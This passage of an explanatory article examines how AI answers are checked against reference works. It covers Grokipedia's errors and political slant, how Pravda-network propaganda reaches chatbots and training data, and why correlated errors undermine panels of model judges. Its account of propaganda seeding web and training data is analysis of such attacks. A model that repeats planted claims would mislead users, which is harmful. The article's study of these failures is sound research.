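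A comparison would catch a mistake like the merged baseball player more easily than one like the story about the tweets. The merged player conflicts with Wikipedia and almost everything else in print. The story about the tweets was already online before Grokipedia existed, so another model could have learned it from the same pages, and comparing that model with Grokipedia would then show no conflict.

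### Which way Grokipedia leans

Musk presented Grokipedia as a correction to Wikipedia's left-wing bias. Yasseri and Mohammadi tested this by checking the political leaning of the news outlets that each article cites. Entries that closely follow Wikipedia showed almost no shift. The rewritten ones cited more right-leaning outlets than their Wikipedia counterparts, especially on religion and history, although their sources still leaned left overall. Yasseri and Mohammadi suspect that Grokipedia's creators chose this shift, but they can't verify it because xAI has not published its instructions to the model.

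Vlahos and colleagues studied the text of Grokipedia and Wikipedia articles rather than their footnotes. They collected articles from both on 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world, and asked four language models to rate each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favour). On average, the models rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles and 29.7% of Wikipedia's as biased either way. The researchers then compared the ratings with experts' assessments of each politician's party. Grokipedia's articles were rated more favourable to politicians from economically right-wing parties and less favourable to those from parties that support gay rights, while Wikipedia's were rated more favourable to the latter group. Party ideology accounted for 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's.

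The percentage of articles rated as biased depends heavily on which model does the rating. Claude rated only 25% of all the articles as neutral, while DeepSeek rated 86.9% as neutral. The ranking is more stable, since all four models, including Grok, found more bias in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia. But the models may favor Wikipedia, because Vlahos and colleagues based their definition of neutrality on Wikipedia's own policy, and models trained on Wikipedia may be inclined to rate its tone as neutral. Removing the definition from the prompt left 86% of the ratings unchanged in a test on 100 pairs, which addresses the concern about the definition but not the one about training. Nobody has yet checked the ratings against those of human readers.

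Koch and Posztos (2026), in *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum*, avoid part of this problem by comparing the biographies of 1,614 past and present American politicians with how the politicians voted. For each sentence in a biography, a program estimated the probability that its author supports conservatives and the probability that its author supports liberals. The average difference between the two is the biography's "lean". For example, Wikipedia reports neutrally that Governor Mike DeWine of Ohio signed a law restricting abortion. Grokipedia's sentence on the same event begins "A longstanding pro-life advocate". The program's estimate that the author supports conservatives is almost 0 for Wikipedia's sentence and almost 1 for Grokipedia's.

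In February 2026, 89% of Republican biographies leaned further right in Grokipedia than in Wikipedia, compared with 53% of Democratic ones. Favouritism towards Republicans would explain this, but Koch and Posztos found a better explanation in the voting records of the 1,022 politicians who had served in Congress. The difference in lean between the two encyclopedias approximately follows a straight line:

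shift = 0.067 + 0.227 × *x*

where *x* is a standard score for a politician's votes, running from about −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative). A conservative at 0.5 gets a shift of 0.18 to the right, and a liberal at −0.5 gets a shift of about 0.05 to the left. The shift is zero near −0.3, and since there are Democrats on both sides of that point, their average hardly moves. Koch and Posztos conclude that Grokipedia exaggerates existing differences, perhaps because the model writes about each politician in the voice of that politician's supporters. Republicans whose races had received money from Musk's political action committee showed no clear extra shift, although there were only 27 of them.

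The two studies of politicians don't fully agree. If the model adopted the voice of each politician's supporters, it should flatter socially liberal politicians too, but Vlahos and colleagues found it harsher on them. The discrepancy might come from the different samples (ministers in many countries versus American politicians) or the different measures (favourable treatment versus apparent allegiance). Koch and Posztos also acknowledge that their program can't always distinguish taking a politician's side from describing the politician's views.

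Slant like this is hard to catch by comparing texts. The two sentences about DeWine are compatible, so a program that looked for contradictions would pass both.

### Who cites Grokipedia and who edits it

Other companies' chatbots use Grokipedia as a source. *The Guardian* reported in January 2026 that ChatGPT had cited it in tests. The Ahrefs analysis from March counted about 356,000 citations across AI systems, mostly in ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode, or about 1.4% of Wikipedia's total. A user who checks ChatGPT's answer with Grok may therefore be relying on Grok for both answers.

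Many people read Grokipedia indirectly, so it ought to correct its mistakes, but for part of 2026 it did not. Readers can suggest changes, but Grok decides on them, and CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reported in February that Grok was also submitting a growing share of the suggestions. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 pages with suggested edits and found no decision dated after late April. SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, sold shares to the public on June 12. Readers asked for its entry to be updated, but in August it still didn't mention the sale. By then, about 13,000 suggestions were waiting. The edit log was also unreliable, because a mass rewrite in March had made many accepted edits appear as rejected.

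Editing resumed in late September. CHIP Online's *Aylarca sessiz kalan Grokipedia yeniden uyandı* (2026) reports that Grok began rechecking entries and processing readers' suggestions again. Version 0.3 followed, with a redesigned page for live edits, according to IT之家's *马斯克的AI维基百科Grokipedia推出v0.3版本* (2026). Adair still found many entries out of date in November. Most of the measurements above describe earlier versions, and the entries have since changed considerably. Entries on the politicians that Vlahos and colleagues studied fell from an average of about 15,500 words in version 0.1 to 6,500 in version 0.2. The political shift has changed less. Koch and Posztos repeated their February measurement in November, after the March rewrite, and got almost the same result.

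### The Pravda network

People can also deliberately spread errors to both a model and its sources. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites, has used AI tools to publish millions of pieces of propaganda. Its pages could affect a chatbot through web search or training data, and researchers disagree about how much they do.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims from the network and reported in March 2025 that 33% of the answers repeated them. Later that year, in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov and colleagues reported that four chatbots repeated disinformation in 5% of their answers and cited pro-Kremlin disinformation sites in 8%. NPR and NewsGuard found in an August 2026 test that chatbots mostly debunked the claims.

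The wording of the questions accounts for some of the gap. NewsGuard presented each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request from someone who wanted to spread it. Two-thirds of its prompts therefore pushed the chatbot towards the false answer. That is a reasonable test of whether a determined user can get propaganda, but it will overstate how often an ordinary user gets it.

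The counts also measure different things. A chatbot can cite a Pravda page to call it unreliable, and it can repeat a claim without citing anything, so citation and repetition rates can differ. The choice of claims matters too, because NewsGuard started from stories that the network was known to have spread, some of which had little other coverage. By August 2026 the chatbots were also newer, and they had more debunking to find because journalists had been writing about the network for more than a year. The results don't show how much each difference contributed.

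Alyukov and colleagues explain the remaining cases differently. They argue that chatbots cite these sites mainly on obscure questions that reputable outlets have barely covered, so the search returns whatever exists. On this view, the main problem is thin coverage, and describing the citations as the result of a successful campaign to manipulate chatbots overstates the network's influence.

The two explanations are largely compatible, because planted pages would have the most effect where there is nothing else to read. The disagreement is about how much the planting adds. Settling it would require comparing subjects with equally thin coverage, some that the network had published on and some that it had not. None of these tests made that comparison.

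They also tested answers, which can reflect web search, training or both. *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, looked at training data directly. It found 37 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Each monthly crawl contains about 2 billion pages, so even if all 40,000 had been in a single crawl, they would have been one page in 50,000. That share is negligible for a widely reported event, but the network's pages could be most of the training text about a claim that nobody else has written about.

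But a page in Common Crawl doesn't necessarily end up in a model, because developers filter the crawl first. DFRLab tested what gets through by giving Llama 3.1 405B the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it could continue word for word. This worked almost perfectly for a 2023 article by RT, a Russian state broadcaster, that contained false claims about American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The test failed for a site from another Russian campaign, even though nearly 10,000 of that site's pages were in the archive. DFRLab couldn't test the Pravda network this way, since most of its pages are newer than the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023.

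DFRLab has shown that state propaganda can get into a model's weights, but not that the Pravda network's propaganda has. Its statement that the network's pages will "almost certainly" skew future models is a forecast. A model that can recite an article also won't necessarily present its claims as true. The test used a version of Llama that continues text and has had no post-training, and a chatbot that could recite the RT article might still call its claims false when asked about them.

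If Pravda pages survive filtering, checking a model's answer against web search will be less useful on the subjects they dominate. The model could have learned a claim from one page of the network, and the search could return another page that makes the same claim.

### The retriever as a third source of bias

Besides the model and the reference corpus, a RAG system has a retriever, which determines which passages the model reads. Most retrievers use an embedder like the one that measured Grokipedia's similarity to Wikipedia. The embedder converts the question and every passage in the corpus into lists of numbers, and the retriever selects the passages whose lists are closest to the question's. Because the embedder learned from text which passages count as close, it can have its own biases.

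Suppose a corpus contains 100 relevant passages about a disputed policy, 60 in favour and 40 against, and a retriever selects ten for the model to read. An unbiased retriever would select about six in favour and four against. One biased in favour might select eight and two, and one biased slightly against might select five and five. The last selection is even only because the retriever's bias cancels the corpus's. The model can then add its own slant when it summarises the passages.

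Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) studied how these leanings combine in *Mitigating Bias in RAG*. They trained 120 embedders with different degrees of gender and political bias and tried them with six language models. For a given model and task, the bias of the final answers followed the embedder's bias in roughly a straight line:

bias of the answers ≈ *a* + *s* × bias of the embedder

Here *a* is the bias that remains with a neutral embedder, so it comes from the model and the corpus. The slope *s* measures how strongly the answers depend on the choice of passages, and it varied considerably between models and tasks.

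A neutral embedder therefore gives neutral answers only if *a* is zero. With made-up values of *a* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.5, the embedder would need a bias of −0.4 to make the answers neutral. Kim and colleagues found that embedders with an opposite bias could offset the bias of the rest of the system. But if *s* were 0.1, the required bias would be −2, which may be more than any usable embedder can have. Changing the embedder also won't help when every relevant passage in the corpus takes the same side, because the retriever can't return relevant passages from the other side.

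This method also requires knowing what an unbiased answer would look like. Kim and colleagues could define one for gender and politics, for instance as an even split between men and women. No such rule exists for a composer's birth year, and splitting the answers evenly between 1912 and 1921 would not improve them.

Retrievers may also favour text written by language models. *Neural Retrievers are Biased Towards LLM-Generated Content* (Dai et al., 2024) found that embedding-based retrievers tended to rank passages by human authors below versions that language models had rewritten with the same meaning. This may be partly because many embedders are adapted from language models. Nobody seems to have tested this on encyclopedias, but if the preference extends to them, a retriever choosing between a Wikipedia paragraph and Grok's paraphrase of it would tend to pick the paraphrase, along with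 any mistakes Grok had added.

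## Why agreement is weak evidence when errors are shared

The example of 1,000 yes/no questions assumed that the model and the reference made mistakes independently. That assumption fails if the model learned from the reference, or if both took their facts from the same web pages. The two can then be wrong together far more often, even if each is as accurate as before.

### The same accuracies with shared errors

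Suppose again that the model is right on 80% of the questions and the reference on 90%, but that their errors now have a correlation of 0.5. Correlation, written ρ, is 0 when the errors are independent and 1 when the two sources are wrong on exactly the same questions. The counts become:

| | Reference right | Reference wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 780 | 20 | 800 |
| **Model wrong** | 120 | 80 | 200 |
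| **Total** | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Conflicts fall from 260 to 140, while joint errors rise from 20 to 80. Neither source has become more accurate, but agreement rises from 74% to 86%, which would look like an improvement to someone with only the totals. Four times as many errors now appear to be confirmed.

This person might try to estimate the hidden errors by assuming that the sources are independent and equally accurate. With 260 conflicts, the estimate is 24 joint errors, close to the true 20. With 140 conflicts, the estimate is about six, but the true number is 80.

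When errors are correlated, agreement also gives a reader almost no extra reason to trust the reference. Before any check, the reference has a 90% chance of being right. If the model agrees and the errors are independent, the chance rises to 720/740, or 97.3%. With a correlation of 0.5, it rises only to 780/860, or 90.7%. Ludwig Wittgenstein described the extreme case in *Philosophical Investigations*, where someone buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure the news is true.

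### How far errors can overlap

If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two error rates, then

P(both wrong) = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The term *p*₁*p*₂ is the overlap expected by chance, and the rest comes from the correlation. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.02 + 0.06 = 0.08. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, apply the formula to two models judging false claims, where "both wrong" means both accept the same false claim. The formula also applies to any two sources whose answers are either right or wrong.

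The error rates alone set limits on the overlap:

max(0, *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1) ≤ P(both wrong) ≤ min(*p*₁, *p*₂)

The upper limit holds because two sources can't be wrong together more often than the better one is wrong. The lower limit is above zero only if the error rates add up to more than 1, because then some errors must overlap. In the example, there could be anywhere from 0 to 100 joint errors, so we can't infer much from each source's accuracy about how well one checks the other.

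At 100 joint errors, the model repeats every mistake in the reference. The correlation between their errors is only 2/3, because sources with different error rates can't be wrong on exactly the same questions. Agreement is now a slight reason to doubt the reference, which is right in 800 of the 900 cases where the model agrees with it (89%) and in all 100 where the model disagrees.

A related quantity is the share of one source's errors that the other exposes by disagreeing:

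share exposed = 1 − P(both wrong)/*p*

where *p* is the error rate of the source under examination. With independent errors, the model exposes 80% of the reference's errors and the reference exposes 90% of the model's. With a correlation of 0.5, these shares fall to 20% and 60%.

A checker can reduce joint errors by being more accurate or less correlated with what it checks. Independence can make up for a lot of inaccuracy. A reference that was wrong on 40% of the questions, with errors independent of the model's, would also leave 80 joint errors (0.2 × 0.4 = 8%). But it would produce 440 conflicts, and the model would be right in most of them.

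### How often models make the same mistake

On questions that aren't yes/no, a joint error stays hidden only if the models give the same wrong answer. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore focuses on the questions that every model in a group gets wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer. It used existing multiple-choice results for 71 models on Helm, a Stanford test collection, and for 349 models on a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models. When two models both missed a Helm question, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On Hugging Face the figures were 42% and 13%. At the Helm rate, 48 of the 80 joint errors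 in the example would go undetected because the two answers would match. The other 32 would appear as conflicts in which both answers were wrong.

Models from the same company gave the same wrong answers more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two models.

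They also tried using one model's answers as the answer key for the others. Models weaker than the judge received inflated scores because mistakes they shared with the judge were marked correct. Stronger models lost marks on questions they answered correctly and the judge got wrong. Grading the model against the reference in the 1,000-question example distorts its score in the same way. Its true accuracy is 80%, but it scores 74% when the errors are independent and 86% when they have a correlation of 0.5.

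Newer models still make the same mistakes as each other. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions without web access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

Some of these shared errors may come from flaws in the test. All the models missed the same five questions, but Manrique and colleagues judged one of the five ambiguous, and another depended on a document that the prompt didn't include. A question that 14 models missed had an answer option reading "thirty percent (10%)". Flaws like these make accurate models look as if they share an error, so measured correlations can be too high. They can also be too low, because a mistake shared by the models and the answer key isn't counted as an error.

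### Different families, similar blind spots

A natural remedy for shared errors is to check one company's model against another's. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 downloadable models from five families, asking each whether the claims in a fixed set were true. On average, both models in a pair accepted 30.2% of the false claims, partly because the models tended to answer yes to everything. Removing the effect of that tendency lowered the rate to 13.3%.

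The researchers also used *probes*, simple classifiers that predict from a model's internal activity whether a claim is true. The two probes in a pair both accepted 9.1% of the false claims. Their errors were at least as correlated as those of the written answers, even though probes bypass any habits of speech the models share. Probes shared fewer errors than the written answers mainly because they made fewer errors overall. In the formula, the chance term fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%.

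Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 with one type of probe and from 0.42 to 0.35 with another. But false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with the first type, and rose from 8.4% to 8.9% with the second. The rise came from two families that had only one model each. Those models were less accurate than average and could only appear in mixed pairs. Without them, the second type of probe gave 8.4% for both same-family and mixed pairs. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so choosing the right pair matters much more than choosing different families.

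An average correlation can also hide a stronger correlation between models' errors on false claims, which are the ones a check is supposed to catch. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) estimated correlations separately for true and false items. On questions of fact, it found some pairs of models whose errors were more strongly correlated on the false items.

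### What nine votes are worth

If two checkers share errors, one could add more checkers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much this helps, using nine models from seven families. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it, or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each pair, and Kohli took the majority label as correct.

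The measure comes from survey statistics. The average of *k* independent votes has a variance of σ²/*k*. If the errors have an average pairwise correlation of φ, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*k* − 1)φ. The *effective number of votes* is the number of independent votes that would give the same variance:

*n*_eff = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

For Kohli's panel of nine judges, φ was 0.391, so *n*_eff = 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9/4.128 = 2.18. As *k* grows, *n*_eff approaches 1/φ, or about 2.6, so a panel of any size with the same φ would be equivalent to fewer than three independent judges.

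Majority voting among the nine judges got 72.0% of the pairs right, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. In a simulation of independent judges with the same error rates, voting got about 94% right. All nine judges were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. On 29 of the 51, they all gave the same wrong label, so the votes showed no sign of a problem. Those 29 pairs were 9.1% of the 319 on which the judges were unanimous.

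Ambiguous sentences might explain some of this, because a model that reads a sentence differently from most people isn't necessarily mistaken. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of the people agreed, the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.456. In each of the three most correlated pairs of judges, the two models came from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most correlated pair.

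Kohli estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same kinds of task. The comparison somewhat favours people, because the same crowd's majority vote determined which answers counted as correct.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended the panel to 32 models on similar data and still found only 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes. The result also extends beyond sentence pairs. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026), models predicted which of two versions of a product would do better in an experiment on users, and panels of 16 votes amounted to about 1.9 to 2.6 effective votes. The paper recommends comparing how often judges agree with each other to how often they are correct before drawing conclusions from a consensus.

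### What pairwise correlations leave out

The effective number of votes is a summary of pairs, and with three or more checkers, pairs don't determine how often everyone is wrong together. Four questions are enough to show this. Imagine that checkers A, B and C are each wrong on two of them, in one of two patterns:

| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 | Question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Wrong in the first pattern** | A and B | A and C | B and C | nobody |
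| **Wrong in the second pattern** | A | B | C | A, B and C |

In both patterns, every pair of checkers is wrong together on exactly one question, so all the pairwise correlations are the same. But in the first pattern at least one checker is right on every question, while in the second all three are wrong on question 4.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) proves the general result and shows that it matters in practice. On 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on 17, or 5.2%, so any system that picks one of their answers, by voting or otherwise, can be right on at most 94.8%. A statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation predicted that all the models would fail on only 2.3%. With only 17 cases the true rate is uncertain, but its 95% interval of 3.0% to 8.1% lies above the prediction. Some of the 17 failures might be due to faults in the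 answer key or the grading, as in the Colombian test.

### A lower bound that needs no answer key

All these measurements required someone to know the right answers. Gorbett and colleagues found a way to prove that some shared errors exist without knowing the answers. They pair each claim with its opposite, so that exactly one of the two must be true, and ask both models about each claim separately. One pair is "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". A model that accepts both claims has made a mistake, so if two models both accept both, they must share an error. The fraction of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, and the true rate of false agreement can't be lower.

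For example, two models might both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and also both accept the true claim in 6 of those 10. False agreement is then 10% and the floor is 6%. In the other 4 pairs, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, which Gorbett and colleagues call a *flip*. A flip is as consistent as a correct answer, so checking for consistency can't distinguish them.

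More unlabelled data cannot reveal when two models both accept a false claim and reject its true opposite. If both accept "larger" and reject "smaller", their answers would be the same whichever claim was true. For the same reason, no calculation from the answers alone can rule out that everything the two models agree on is false.

The floor accounted for 30% to 78% of false agreement, depending on the dataset, once the models' tendency to answer yes was removed. On three of the datasets, 8% to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, and the floor established that at least 2% to 11% were. It works worst on models that rarely contradict themselves, which are the ones people would most like to use as checkers. It also depends on each pair containing at least one false claim, because accepting two true claims is not an error.

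The method would help little with the composer who was born in 1921 but whose birth year is given as 1912 by both the model and the encyclopedia. If we asked about "born before 1915" and "born in 1915 or later", both sources would give the first as true and the second as false, so the error would add nothing to the floor.

### Why an error common to every checker stays hidden

Adding checkers does not solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove this for judges that give numerical scores to a model's answers. Leaving out fixed differences in how generous the judges are, each score has three parts:

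score from judge *j* = true quality + *c* + *u*ⱼ

Here *c* is an error that all the judges make on that answer, and *u*ⱼ is an error that only judge *j* makes. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from *c* leaves every score unchanged, along with the disagreement between judges, so we can't tell from the scores which values are correct. If three judges give an answer 7, 8 and 9, its true quality may be 8, with errors of −1, 0 and +1, or it may be 5, with errors of +2, +3 and +4.

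If the two kinds of error are independent of each other and across judges, the variances for *J* judges are

variance of the average's error = Var(*c*) + Var(*u*)/*J*

expected disagreement = Var(*u*) × (*J* − 1)/*J*

These equations resemble the survey formula, with *c* in place of bias. Adding judges shrinks the second term of the first equation but doesn't change Var(*c*). With Var(*c*) = 4 and Var(*u*) = 1, going from three judges to 100 would lower the variance of the average's error only from 4.33 to 4.01. The expected disagreement would be the same if Var(*c*) were zero, because the second equation doesn't contain *c*. Disagreement therefore measures only the errors that averaging reduces.

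Afrin and Shihab conclude that detecting a shared error requires either outside evidence (an anchor) or an assumption about how the errors behave. Methods that estimate the reliability of many sources from their agreement rely on such an assumption, often that the errors are independent. The theorem also applies to the consistency floor, which needs no answer key but uses the outside fact that exactly one claim in each pair is true.

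### The case for diverse panels

Panels of different models can still be useful, and several studies report large gains from them. How large depends on what the panel replaces.

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) popularized the idea of using a panel of models as graders. Three small models from different companies graded answers to factual questions by comparing them with a reference answer. The paper measured how well the majority matched human graders using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On the Natural Questions dataset, the panel scored 0.763, while the much larger GPT-4 scored 0.627 and cost more than seven times as much. But the best of the three small models scored 0.749 alone. GPT-4 improved to 0.725 when the prompt told it not to overthink, so most of the gap between it and the panel came from the instructions.

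Liu (2026) makes the strongest case in *LLMs as a Jury*. One model wrote 12 solutions to each problem, and Liu compared choosing the most common answer with choosing the answer that most of a panel of four different models reached. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the panel raised accuracy from 36.7% to 56.7%, a gain of six problems out of 30. No way of choosing among the 12 solutions could have done better. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the gain was 2.6 points, which could be due to chance.

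The panel helped because errors were less correlated between answers from different model families (0.47) than between repeated answers from one model (0.68). How often wrong answers match also depends on the answer format. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so wrong answers rarely match, while multiple-choice questions limit them to the listed options, which makes matches more likely. All four models gave the same wrong answer on 14.3% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge with up to ten options, 3.0% of the GPQA questions and none of the AIME problems.

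Those percentages are shares of all questions, which makes unanimous answers look more reliable than they are. When all four models agreed, they were right 99.5% of the time on 500 mathematics problems, but only 76.9% of the time on GPQA and 70.2% on MMLU-Pro. The shared errors on GPQA often came from a convention that every model applied, such as giving a quantity in the usual textbook unit.

| Panel | Compared with | Difference |
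|---|---|---|
| Three small models (Verga and colleagues) | GPT-4 | +0.136, +0.065 and +0.037 kappa on three datasets |
| The same three | The best of the three | +0.014, +0.004 and −0.006 kappa |
| Four models (Liu) | 12 answers from one model | +20.0 points on AIME 2024, +2.6 on GPQA |
| Nine models (Kohli) | The best of the nine | +0.2, −6.5 and −2.5 points on three datasets |
| 15 models (Manrique and colleagues) | The average of the 15 | About +10 points |
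| The same 15 | The best of the 15 | −6.2 points |

Panels clearly beat an average member and repeated answers from one model, but they rarely beat their best member by much. In the Colombian test, the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4%, but voting could not identify which one. The loss isn't entirely due to shared errors, since the panel also included models that were right less than 60% of the time. Chen likewise found that combining models rarely beats the best one, although a diverse group beats repeated samples from one model of similar quality.

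Liu accepts that a vote may do worse than the strongest member when abilities are very unequal, but reasonably points out that people rarely know in advance which member is strongest. Finding out requires questions with known answers, and the best model on one subject may not be the best on another. The same questions could also show which models' errors overlap. Li and colleagues started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced at most two members with less redundant ones, most of which ranked far lower in accuracy. The new panels were more accurate, but only by 0.10 to 1.10 percentage points.

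### From model judges to reference works

These studies all measured language models checking or outvoting other language models. None measured the error correlation between a model and an encyclopedia, so figures such as 0.39 or two effective votes can't be applied to that pair. The formula for joint error and its bounds still apply, because they require only that each source be right or wrong. Afrin and Shihab's argument also applies, since it would hold equally well if some of the judges were books.

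The correlation between a model's errors and a reference's errors could be higher or lower than the correlation between two models' errors. It should be low for a reference compiled from birth registers or laboratory measurements, and high for a Wikipedia article that the model saw many times in training. It will also vary within one encyclopedia, because some entries rest on archives and others on a press release that many other websites also repeat. An average over all entries would hide this variation, just as a dataset's average hides the differences between pairs of models.

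Encyclopedias have an advantage over a second model because their entries cite sources. A reader can sometimes follow the footnotes and find that two works depend on the same newspaper article, whereas a model's weights don't record where a fact came from. But an encyclopedia leaves out many subjects, and on those there is no agreement or conflict to interpret.

Adding reference works has the same limits as adding judges. Someone might check a claim against a model trained on Wikipedia, the Wikipedia article itself and a Grokipedia entry adapted from it. If their errors had an average correlation of 0.8, the three would be worth 3/(1 + 2 × 0.8), or about 1.15, independent votes.

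## How conflicts are detected and what the detectors miss

The tables of 1,000 yes/no questions are based on the assumption that someone notices every disagreement. Disagreements between one-word answers are easy to notice, but most claims are sentences in longer texts, and a program has to work out whether two claims can both be true. It can compare the two texts directly, measure how much a source changes a model's predictions, look for signs of conflict in the model's internal activity, or search a whole corpus for text that contradicts a claim.

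### Comparing two texts

The most direct detector takes a claim and a passage and labels the passage as supporting the claim, refuting it, or leaving it undecided. Researchers call this task natural language inference (NLI), and Kohli's nine judges did a version of it with their sentence pairs. An NLI model gives each label a probability, and a rule determines from these probabilities whether to flag a conflict. Suppose "refutes" gets 0.4, "supports" 0.1 and "undecided" 0.5. A strict rule that requires "refutes" to be the most probable label would not flag a conflict, but a looser rule that only requires "refutes" to be more probable than "supports" would.

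Cheng, Chan and colleagues (2024) tested both rules in *ECON*. They had a language model make up alternative answers to factual questions and write a passage supporting each answer, real or made up. They labelled a pair of passages as conflicting only if the two supported different answers. Human annotators agreed with 92% of these labels in a sample of 200 pairs. In the results below, precision is the share of flagged pairs that conflict, and recall is the share of conflicting pairs that the detector flags.

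| Detector | Precision, single sentences | Recall, single sentences | Precision, paragraphs | Recall, paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLI model, strict rule | 96.6% | 70.2% | 98.8% | 42.5% |
| Same model, looser rule | 95.6% | 82.3% | 98.3% | 54.8% |
| Larger NLI model, looser rule | 86.0% | 91.9% | 93.1% | 88.8% |
| GPT-4 | 91.8% | 65.6% | 93.9% | 71.4% |

Most of these detectors missed many conflicts, but their flags were usually right. The smaller NLI model did much worse on paragraphs, possibly because it was trained on single sentences. All these models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. But any detector still needs a threshold, and lowering it to catch more conflicts will usually produce more false flags.

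Cheng and colleagues also tested pairs made by changing only the answer in a passage, such as the name of the winner of a 2016 modelling contest. Claude 3 Sonnet detected 80.0% of these conflicts, compared with 74.0% of ordinary ones. The smaller version of AlignScore, a program that checks whether one text contains the facts in another, detected 61.4%, down from 84.0% of ordinary ones. A detector of that kind could easily miss an error introduced when one encyclopedia paraphrased another, because almost everything else in the two texts would match.

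### Measuring how much a source changes the predictions

To look for a conflict between a retrieved page and a model's trained knowledge, software can run the model both with and without the page. *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) does this for every token of the answer. Both runs start from the same question and the same answer so far, and each gives a probability for every possible next token. If the two sets of probabilities, *P* and *Q*, are nearly the same, the method treats the page as neutral at that point. If they differ a lot, it treats the page as conflicting. The usual measure is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can be written as

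divergence = H((*P* + *Q*)/2) − ½H(*P*) − ½H(*Q*)

where H is entropy. With natural logarithms, it runs from 0 for identical probabilities to ln 2, or about 0.693, when no token is possible in both runs.

This example uses the composer's year of birth and treats each year as a single token. Without the page, the model gives 1912 a probability of 0.9 and 1921 a probability of 0.1. With the page, the two probabilities are reversed. The divergence is 0.37.

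Now suppose that the model knows nothing about the composer and considers 100 years equally likely, until a page makes it certain of 1921. The divergence is 0.67, almost the maximum. But the page has only filled a gap, and the model had no belief for it to conflict with. So the measure detects that a page has influenced the answer, which can happen without any contradiction. (It also gives no direction: Pham Van and Tran found that false pages caused an average divergence of 0.345 on questions the model could answer correctly unaided and 0.343 on questions it could not.)

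*CoCoA* (2025) combines a different divergence, one more sensitive to unlikely tokens, with the entropy gap, which is how much more certain the model becomes when it has the page. The entropy gap would separate the two composer examples, since it is zero in the first and about 4.6 in the second. But according to *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware* (2026), CoCoA multiplies the entropy gap by a weight and adds it to the divergence to get a conflict score. If the weight is positive, the second example will get the higher conflict score, even though the page only supplied an answer the model didn't know. This makes some sense because these methods were designed to decide how far an answer should follow the page, so the page's influence matters even without a contradiction.

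A page that repeats the model's own mistake will hardly change its predictions, so the divergence will be close to zero.

### Reading the model's activations

Gorbett and colleagues used probes to judge whether claims were true, but probes can also learn to predict from a model's activations whether its input contains a conflict. In *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024) first asked Llama 3 8B questions without any documents to get its own answers. They then repeated each question with a passage that either supported or contradicted that answer. They recorded the model's activations just before the first token of its reply and trained a simple classifier to tell the two cases apart.

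In the early layers the classifier was no better than guessing. Its accuracy rose from about the eighth layer and peaked at about 90% around the fourteenth. The main test used a dataset that creates conflicts by replacing the right answer in a passage with another name, so part of this accuracy might come from the classifier recognising text that the swap made implausible, whatever answer the model would give without the passage.

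Yang and colleagues extended the method to passages that conflict with one another. Their dataset, ContextConflict, has 5,781 examples of six types.

| Type of conflict | How the passages differ | Can they all be true? |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | Some are factually wrong | No |
| Inferential | They lead to incompatible conclusions when combined | No |
| Temporal | Each was true at a different time | Yes |
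| Granularity | They answer at different levels of detail | Yes |
| Ambiguity | They describe different things with the same name | Yes |
| Perspective | They take opposing positions on a disputed question | There may be no single right answer |

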